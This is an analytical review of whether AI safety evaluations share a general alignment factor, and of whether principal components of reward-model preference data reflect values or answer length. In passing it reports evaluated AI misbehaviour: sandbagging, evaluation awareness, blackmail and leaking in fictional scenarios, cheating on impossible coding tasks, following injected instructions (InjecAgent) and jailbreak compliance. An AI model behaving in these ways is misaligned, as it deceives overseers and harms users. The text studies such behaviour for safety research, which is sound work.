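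Some of the other low loadings could be due to easy tests. The average score was 4.83 out of 5 for both sandbagging and evaluation awareness, which leaves little variation for PC1 to explain. With harder scenarios, these behaviours might fit the general factor better or worse.

Having fewer models than behaviours casts less doubt on the existence of the first factor than on its individual loadings, which are imprecise. The factor's eigenvalue of 22.3 is well above the parallel analysis threshold of 5.34. But such a large first factor could hide a second, because a second component would have needed 36% of the variance left over by PC1 to reach the same threshold.

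### Capability, developer or judge?

Across the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the general alignment factor correlated with capability at 0.72. Petrova and Burden infer that capability explains about 52% of the variance in the factor. With so few models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.88, so the true share could be between 16% and 78%.

A rough calculation shows how much of the pattern might survive an adjustment for capability. Assume that every pair of behaviours correlates at 0.54, the average in the data, and that each behaviour correlates at 0.56 with capability. The second figure is 0.72 times a typical loading of 0.78, which is right if capability is related to the behaviours only through PC1. The partial correlation between two behaviours is then

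(0.54 − 0.56²)/(1 − 0.56²) = 0.33

and PC1's share of the variance falls from 55% to 35%. Under these assumptions, capability is responsible for a good part of the general factor, but a large factor remains. The result is sensitive to the 0.72, however. At the ends of its interval, the remaining correlation would be 0.49 or 0.13, and at 0.13 the first eigenvalue would be about 5.7, no larger than random data would produce with 19 models.

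The remaining differences may have more to do with who built the models. The 24 models come from nine developers, and models from the same developer have similar overall scores. Anthropic's three models score between 4.33 and 4.66, and Mistral's three between 2.92 and 3.16. A calculation from the published scores shows that the developer accounts for 85% of the variance in overall alignment, compared with about 35% if models had been assigned to developers at random. Mistral's Large model scores below its Small one, which is hard to explain by capability.

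The factor is too large to be a statistical accident, even allowing for clustering by developer. If the 24 models counted as only nine independent ones, the largest eigenvalue of random data would be about 9, well below 22.3. But the clustering does make Petrova and Burden's caveat about similar training more important. A developer that invests heavily in safety will probably work on deception, privacy and manipulation together, so all three scores will rise even if none affects the others.

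Relying on a single judge is a further concern, because its biases could make scores on different measures correlate (shared-method variance). Petrova and Burden had models from OpenAI and Google rescore about 450 conversations, and the new scores correlated with the original judge's at 0.77 and 0.72. All three judges rated Claude models better by similar margins, which is good evidence against favouritism by the Claude judge but doesn't rule out a preference that all three share, such as for a cautious tone. The human check also leaves room for doubt, because people and the judge mostly agreed on scores but seldom on which failures had occurred (an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement).

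Researchers can test a judge's scores on models known to differ in safety. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compared ordinary safe models with "abliterated" ones, which no longer refuse harmful requests. Some of the judge's scores, including one for bizarre behaviour, varied with model size but did not separate the two groups. If Petrova and Burden's PC1 measures alignment, a model's score on it should fall sharply when someone removes the model's refusals but leaves its capability intact.

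### Agent-safety benchmarks that disagree

*Safety, or Just Capability?*, a July 2026 audit of safety tests for AI agents, suggests the opposite. It covers four benchmarks, three of which had results for enough models to compare. In R-Judge, a model labels records of past agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

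The researchers first tested seven models and found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harm and refusing to cause it. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in magnitude. Two unrelated rankings would produce about as many, so the apparent trade-off was probably due to chance. The estimate from 18 models isn't stable either, and ranges from −0.22 to 0.39 when one developer at a time is left out.

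The audit found no factor when it used rank correlations, but this is weaker evidence against a general safety factor than it sounds, because the table had only five columns, two of them capability tests, and the first eigenvalue narrowly missed the threshold (2.04 against 2.18). The three correlations between the safety benchmarks (0.30, 0.02 and −0.33) are more informative, and they average almost exactly zero.

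At least one of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, seems to measure something other than capability or noise. The researchers also gave the models harmful requests with three published jailbreaks. After adjusting for the two capability tests, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with safety on these requests across 19 models, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.97 when the researchers resampled developers. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both concern compliance with harmful requests, so their results ought to agree, and they do among models of similar measured capability. A high or low correlation between AgentHarm and capability couldn't have shown this.

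Models with similar capability scores also differed widely in behaviour. In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, o3-mini scored 0.99 for safety and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. These evaluations measure something beyond capability, but a good result on one is weak evidence of good results on the others.

### Tasks, scoring and sample

The two studies tested different behaviours, and capability affects their scores in different ways. In Petrova and Burden's scenarios, a model usually needs some competence to do well, such as noticing that a business loses money on every customer. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models in the audit, had the best AgentHarm score (0.89) but recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge. If capability correlates at 0.56 with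 two behaviours, it adds 0.31 to the correlation between them, but it subtracts 0.31 if one of those correlations is −0.56 instead.

Changing the metric can have as large an effect, even when the models' answers stay the same. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. F1 correlated at 0.76 with scores on the MMLU exam questions, while the share of harmless records a model correctly recognises correlated at only 0.16. A program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

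Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight benchmarks with 134 models, far more than either study. One factor explained 47% of the variance but fitted very badly. Three factors explained 77% and fitted well:

- refusal strictness, from three tests of harmful requests and, with the opposite sign, a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful
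- truthfulness, from TruthfulQA and a set of questions that models should decline
- contextual harm, from one test of harmful requests and one about health

The first factor is good evidence against a single safety score. Two of the benchmarks that reward refusing correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with the one that rewards answering, so a model can improve on one kind of safety test while getting worse on another. The truthfulness factor had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01).

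However, the three factors also match how the benchmarks were scored. Language models judged the replies in all four tests in the first group. The two tests in the third group are the only ones scored by searching the reply for set phrases, and the two in the second use other kinds of automatic scorer. "Contextual harm" is especially doubtful, because one of its two tests, AdvBench, consists of plainly harmful requests and seems to belong with refusal strictness. Desai and colleagues found elsewhere that benchmarks with the same scoring format sometimes correlate more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept. Rescoring all the replies with one method would show whether the third factor still appears.

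Using one method throughout has the opposite risk. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found a single dominant factor within one jailbreak benchmark and concluded that models refuse different kinds of harm through a shared mechanism. But one factor is unsurprising when all the questions test refusal in a similar format, and correlations between answers can't show what mechanism produced those answers.

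Which developers' models are sampled also affects the results. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, from OpenAI, analysed a large set of alignment evaluations but used only OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation was 0.107, far below Petrova and Burden's 0.54. PC1 explained 28.2% of the variance, more than the 15.3% to 20.8% in permuted data.

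We would expect these figures if much of Petrova and Burden's factor reflected differences between developers, since those differences can't appear among a single developer's models. But the OpenAI evaluations also come from many sources and use many graders, which would lower the correlations by removing the effect of a common judge. Repeating Petrova and Burden's analysis on the differences between models from the same developer would help separate the two explanations, though it would need more than three or four models from each developer.

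### Changing alignment through training

Training experiments avoid some of these problems, because researchers can change a model's alignment while holding the developer and the amount of computation constant. In the OpenAI study, researchers trained two versions of a model with equal computation. For one version, 5% of the training data rewarded beneficial traits, such as honesty and openness to correction. That version did better on 44 of 53 separate alignment evaluations and significantly worse on three. Averaged across all 53, it did better by 9.1 percentage points.

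In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Capability is unlikely to explain these gains, although equal computation doesn't guarantee equal capability. The experiment shows that good behaviour carries over from one subject to another. It is weaker evidence that training one kind of behaviour improves others, because the health conversations rewarded beneficial behaviour in general. Training on honesty alone and then measuring privacy or acceptance of shutdown would be a better test of a general alignment factor.

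*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) examined how training on a narrow dataset makes a model misbehave more widely. The researchers trained eight models on 13 datasets each and measured the change in eight kinds of misbehaviour. Measuring changes removes fixed differences between the models, including their initial capability. The first principal component explained 77.5% of the variance, with loadings of 0.24 to 0.39 on all eight behaviours.

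The researchers describe this component as "how much" a model changed, which is more cautious than calling it "misalignment". Some training runs may alter a model more than others, which would move all eight behaviours together. The other components capture which behaviours changed, so two models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour can still pose different risks.

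## Do the leading components of preference data reflect values or length?

Developers train language models to behave well partly with preference data, in which a person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn these choices into scores, they usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that someone chooses A is

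P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic curve. An answer that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88%. A reward model learns to give the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and developers then train a chat model to write answers that score highly.

A single score can't represent people who want different things. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) use PCA to split that score into many scores. The leading components could correspond to values such as safety, or simply to the length of the answer.

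### Decomposed Reward Models

Most reward models end in a single layer of weights w, so the reward is w′φ, where φ is the list of activations for a prompt and its answer. Let z be the activations for the chosen answer minus those for the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry probability is then σ(w′z), so a preference amounts to a direction in activation space. Luo and colleagues find such directions, which they call Decomposed Reward Models, in four steps:

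1. Compute the activations for both answers in 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models.
2. Subtract the rejected answer's activations from the chosen answer's.
3. Run PCA on the differences and treat each eigenvector as a separate reward. The sign is arbitrary, so each eigenvector and its negative both count. The first 50 components give 100 rewards.
4. For a new user, measure how badly each reward predicts a few of the user's choices. If Lᵢ is the average loss of reward i, its weight is proportional to exp(−Lᵢ).

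The "users" in the tests are categories of benchmark questions, not people. RewardBench has four categories, including safety and reasoning, and the method gets 15 examples from each. RPR has five, including humour and scientific rigour, and the method gets five examples from each. The table gives the accuracy on both benchmarks. Where Luo and colleagues tried two kinds of random direction, it shows the better result.

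| Source of activations | Benchmark | One trained reward | Random directions | PCA directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-RM | RewardBench | 0.733 | 0.787 | 0.814 |
| Gemma-2B-RM | RPR | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.900 |
| Llama3-8B-RM | RewardBench | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.885 |
| Llama3-8B-RM | RPR | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | RewardBench | 0.759 | 0.770 | 0.830 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | RPR | 0.746 | 0.630 | 0.796 |

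PCA directions do best in every row, but the single trained reward never sees the category's examples. With Gemma-2B-RM, random directions weighted by the same examples achieve about 70% of the improvement. For gemma-2-9b-it, Luo and colleagues report gains of 7.8% and 26% over the single reward, but those figures match the gains over the random column. The gains over the single reward are 9.4% and 6.7%.

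The weighting formula helps explain why random directions work. Let m be the average of z over the user's examples, and let K be the combined weight of an eigenvector v and its negative. The two partly cancel, and the net weight on v is exactly

K tanh(v′m/2)

When a is small, tanh(a) is close to a, so the weighted sum is roughly m restricted to the 50 leading components. The method is therefore close to a difference in means over the user's examples. PCA filters out directions along which answers rarely differ, which is useful when there are only five examples. But if the preferred answers in those five examples happen to be longer, the new reward will favour length too.

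Luo and colleagues call the first component the most informative because it has the highest overall accuracy. On RewardBench it scores 73.5% with Gemma-2B-RM, almost the same as the trained reward. They interpret each later component by the categories it predicts best. One gets 96.4% of the humour comparisons right, and another is best at both storytelling and linguistic creativity. They picked these components from 100 using the same test questions, but luck can't explain scores this high. With about 85 questions, the best of 100 directions with chance accuracy would score around 64%.

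The components' names are less certain than their scores. Luo and colleagues report no control for length and say that they did not examine each direction by hand. The funnier answers in the humour category may also be longer or more informal. The first component is even harder to interpret because Gemma-2B-RM and Llama3-8B-RM were already reward models. Their final activations probably vary a lot along the direction that their original training rewarded, whatever mixture of qualities that was. Results for the individual components of gemma-2-9b-it, an ordinary chat model, would be a better test.

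### PCA hardly uses the choices

If someone had picked the other answer, z would become −z, but zz′ would stay the same. So PCA without centring would return the same components even if a coin toss had decided every choice. Luo and colleagues do centre the differences, which removes the average gap between chosen and rejected answers. That gap is the only information about the choices that could have affected the components.

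Suppose answers differ more in length than in honesty, and the two are unrelated. If people always choose the more honest answer, PC1 will still reflect length and will predict their choices no better than chance.

Luo and colleagues justify PCA with an approximation to the Bradley-Terry objective. For small scores, the average log-probability of the recorded choices is about

−log 2 + w′m/2 − w′Qw/8

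where m is now the average of z over the whole dataset and Q is the average of zz′. Centring sets m to zero and turns Q into the covariance matrix. Every eigenvector is then a point where the objective is flat, as they derive, but the best unit-length w is the eigenvector with the least variance, not the most. They do say that the link to PCA is only approximate. Without centring, the term w′m/2 rewards directions along which chosen answers consistently beat rejected ones, which is what a preference should mean.

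Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its paired answers differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict people's choices. PCA on answer differences finds measurable preferences. In Luo and colleagues' method, people's choices matter mainly in the fourth step, when a few examples set the weights.

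### How much of a reward is length?

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), the classic evidence on this question, Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models against reward models for three kinds of data: web questions with human choices (WebGPT), technical questions with upvotes (Stack), and synthetic dialogues (RLCD). On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

To see how much of the improvement in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. The gains within bands made up 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The 2% is uncertain because few answers from before training were similar in length to answers from after it. When they kept the model closer to its starting point, the figure for WebGPT was 15%.

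They also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on closeness to a target length. With other language models as judges, the model trained this way beat the original model about as often as the one trained on the learned reward did: 56% against 58% on WebGPT, 59% against 58% on Stack and 64% against 63% on RLCD. However, on WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of comparisons, although these answers were longer than those from the length-trained model. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length that raised the win rate.

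A weak preference for length in the data can become a strong one in the reward model. On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer agrees with only 55.7% of the human choices. But among answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, so a component that matched these scores would share about half its variance with length.

Some newer reward models are biased against long answers rather than towards them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models choose between correct and wrong answers to school maths problems. The correct answers were either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). A model with no length bias should pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model based on DeBERTa picked it more often when it was padded. Several newer models picked it less often when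 it was padded, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data curated to remove the preference for long answers.

*PIKA* (2025), a synthetic dataset, shows a milder bias towards length. Reward and length had a correlation of 0.31 over 5,000 prompts, and the reward model picked the longest of five answers 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Length hardly matters in Community Alignment, a large dataset of human choices. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the longer answer by word count won 50.8% of 66,540 comparisons. Whether a leading component reflects length therefore has to be checked for each dataset and reward model.

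Length is one of several surface features to check. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures biases towards exclamation marks, bold text and the number of paragraphs.

### Removing a length effect

Suppose model X beats model Y 80% of the time when its answer is 100 words longer, and 50% of the time when its answer is 100 words shorter. The log-odds of a win are 1.39 and 0. If ℓ is the difference in length in hundreds of words, the line through these two points is

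log-odds of a win = 0.69 + 0.69ℓ

The coefficient on ℓ is the length effect. Setting ℓ to zero removes this effect and gives X a win rate of 67% at equal length. If X writes the longer answer in 90% of comparisons, its unadjusted win rate is 77%.

Two public leaderboards adopted this idea in 2024. Length-controlled AlpacaEval uses a regression to estimate how often a judge model would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as the baseline's. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models, added style control, which includes length and formatting as extra terms in the Bradley-Terry model. Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate on Chatbot Arena by 19 percentage points after controlling for length.

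Regressing reward on length can't show whether length was a bias or a sign of quality, because length and reward can have the same joint distribution in both cases. Suppose a reward has a variance of 1 and rises by 0.6 for every standard deviation of length. Subtracting 0.6 times the standardised length leaves a variance of 0.64. If the reward was quality plus an unrelated bias towards length, the remainder is exactly quality. But if the reward was already accurate, and longer answers were better because they contained more correct information, the remainder correlates at only 0.8 with quality. Between two equally good answers, the remainder would be higher for the shorter one.

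Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, yet a chat model trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers that won 57% of comparisons with the standard version. Balancing also discards data, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

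A length correction can work across a whole dataset but fail among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested a published method that fits a smooth curve to the relation between length and reward. Across all AlpacaEval answers, it cut the average size of the correlation between the two from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one because Bradley-Terry compares answers to the same prompt.

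Removing one bias may also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on every token. At the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty had neither effect. A plausible reason is that hedging adds words and reward models tend to score it lower. They note that neither leaderboard reports changes in other features, so a ranking adjusted for length could miss this kind of shift.

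### Finding preferences by other means

Like Luo and colleagues, Movva and colleagues start from the differences between answers, but they use people's choices to decide which differences matter. They train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two answers' text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The autoencoder has 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair, and a language model describes each one in words. A logistic regression then estimates each feature's effect on the choice, with the difference in word count as a control. Without that control, features that resemble length appear among the preferences.

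Across seven datasets, these features achieved an average of 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. In one dataset where people had explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

Many of the preferences concern style, but others come closer to values. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, often because people preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, while in HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, people preferred the refusal. Jokes helped on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. Luo and colleagues ran PCA on a mixture of datasets that includes HH-RLHF. In such a mixture, a component could describe a real difference between answers even if the people who gave the preferences disagree about which end of the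 component is better.

Another method, Inverse Constitutional AI, prompts a language model to propose written principles that would explain the choices in preference data, such as a preference for concise answers. Movva and colleagues compared it with their own method, which found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences. Their method also found a preference for unsafe answers on Chatbot Arena that Inverse Constitutional AI missed.

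Two other methods use sparse autoencoders within the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes one feature that responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. In *SparseRM* (2025), four of the ten leading features for a truthfulness dataset concern whether statements are correct. These labels describe the text that activates each feature. They sound more like values than "first component" does, but they don't show whether people choose answers for those reasons.

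Low-rank reward models look for differences between people. *LoRe* (2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) learn a few basic rewards that everyone shares, and give each person a set of weights on them. Eldagla and colleagues split those weights into a shared part and a personal part, so that the reward for person u is

φ′V(w + dᵤ)

where the columns of V are the basic rewards, w holds the shared weights and dᵤ holds the person's deviations. As with rotation in factor analysis, many different choices of V give the same predictions, so they interpret only the combined directions Vw and V(w + dᵤ).

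On Community Alignment, the shared direction was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the original reward model. The personal parts added nothing (−0.07 points, SD 0.19), and learning a new person's weights from 5 to 50 choices was never better than using the shared direction. The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. A user's own direction was 40 points more accurate than another user's on synthetic users with planted preferences, but the difference was about zero on the real data.

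People still differ in what they prefer. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators, unlike the majority, prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists. Adjusting only that preference, using 16 conversations per person, improved prediction by 1.1%. The gain is small, but fitting one well-chosen feature takes far less data than fitting a full set of weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises low-rank methods for treating each person's weights as exact.

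Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in *LoRe*'s released code that shows that a dominant direction can be misleading. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the model with added brackets and quotation marks. All the basic rewards converged on this difference, and accuracy on new comparisons was about 98%. With the formatting fixed, accuracy fell to about 59%. The new comparisons had the same brackets, so testing on them didn't reveal the error.

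### What would show that a component reflects a value

A researcher could choose a component's sign and name using one group of people, then test it on different people and prompts, using only pairs of answers with nearly equal lengths and similar formatting. If the component reflects a value that most people share, people should still choose the higher-scoring answer more often than chance. If it reflects a value on which people differ, those who say they hold the value should choose that answer more often than those who don't. A person's own weights should also predict their choices better than another person's weights would.

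Eldagla and colleagues' shared direction comes close to passing the first test, although it isn't a principal component. It worked as well for 60 people whose choices weren't used to fit it, and length can't explain its accuracy on Community Alignment, where word count predicts almost nothing. It transfers less well to other prompts. A direction fitted to PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested topics, was 59.8% accurate on Community Alignment, below the original reward model's 63.6%.

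The shared direction also has no convincing name. Its largest cosine with any of 11 concept directions was 0.08, for confidence, so confidence accounts for about 0.6% of its squared length. The concept directions also depended on which model wrote the example texts. For repetition, the directions from two models had a cosine of −0.25, so they pointed partly in opposite directions. When the researchers fitted the shared direction separately to two halves of the annotators, the two versions had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92. The ranking of answers is therefore much more stable than the direction, so a name should be based on which answers score highly rather than on cosines.

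New prompts are especially important for checking the name given to a feature. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise sustainability win 34 percentage points less often, even after controlling for length. "Opposition to environmentalism" would probably be the wrong name for this feature, because 75% of the annotators place themselves at the political centre or on the left, and when Movva and colleagues read the examples, sustainability was mostly unrelated to the user's question. The same people might well prefer answers that mention sustainability when the prompt is about reducing household waste.
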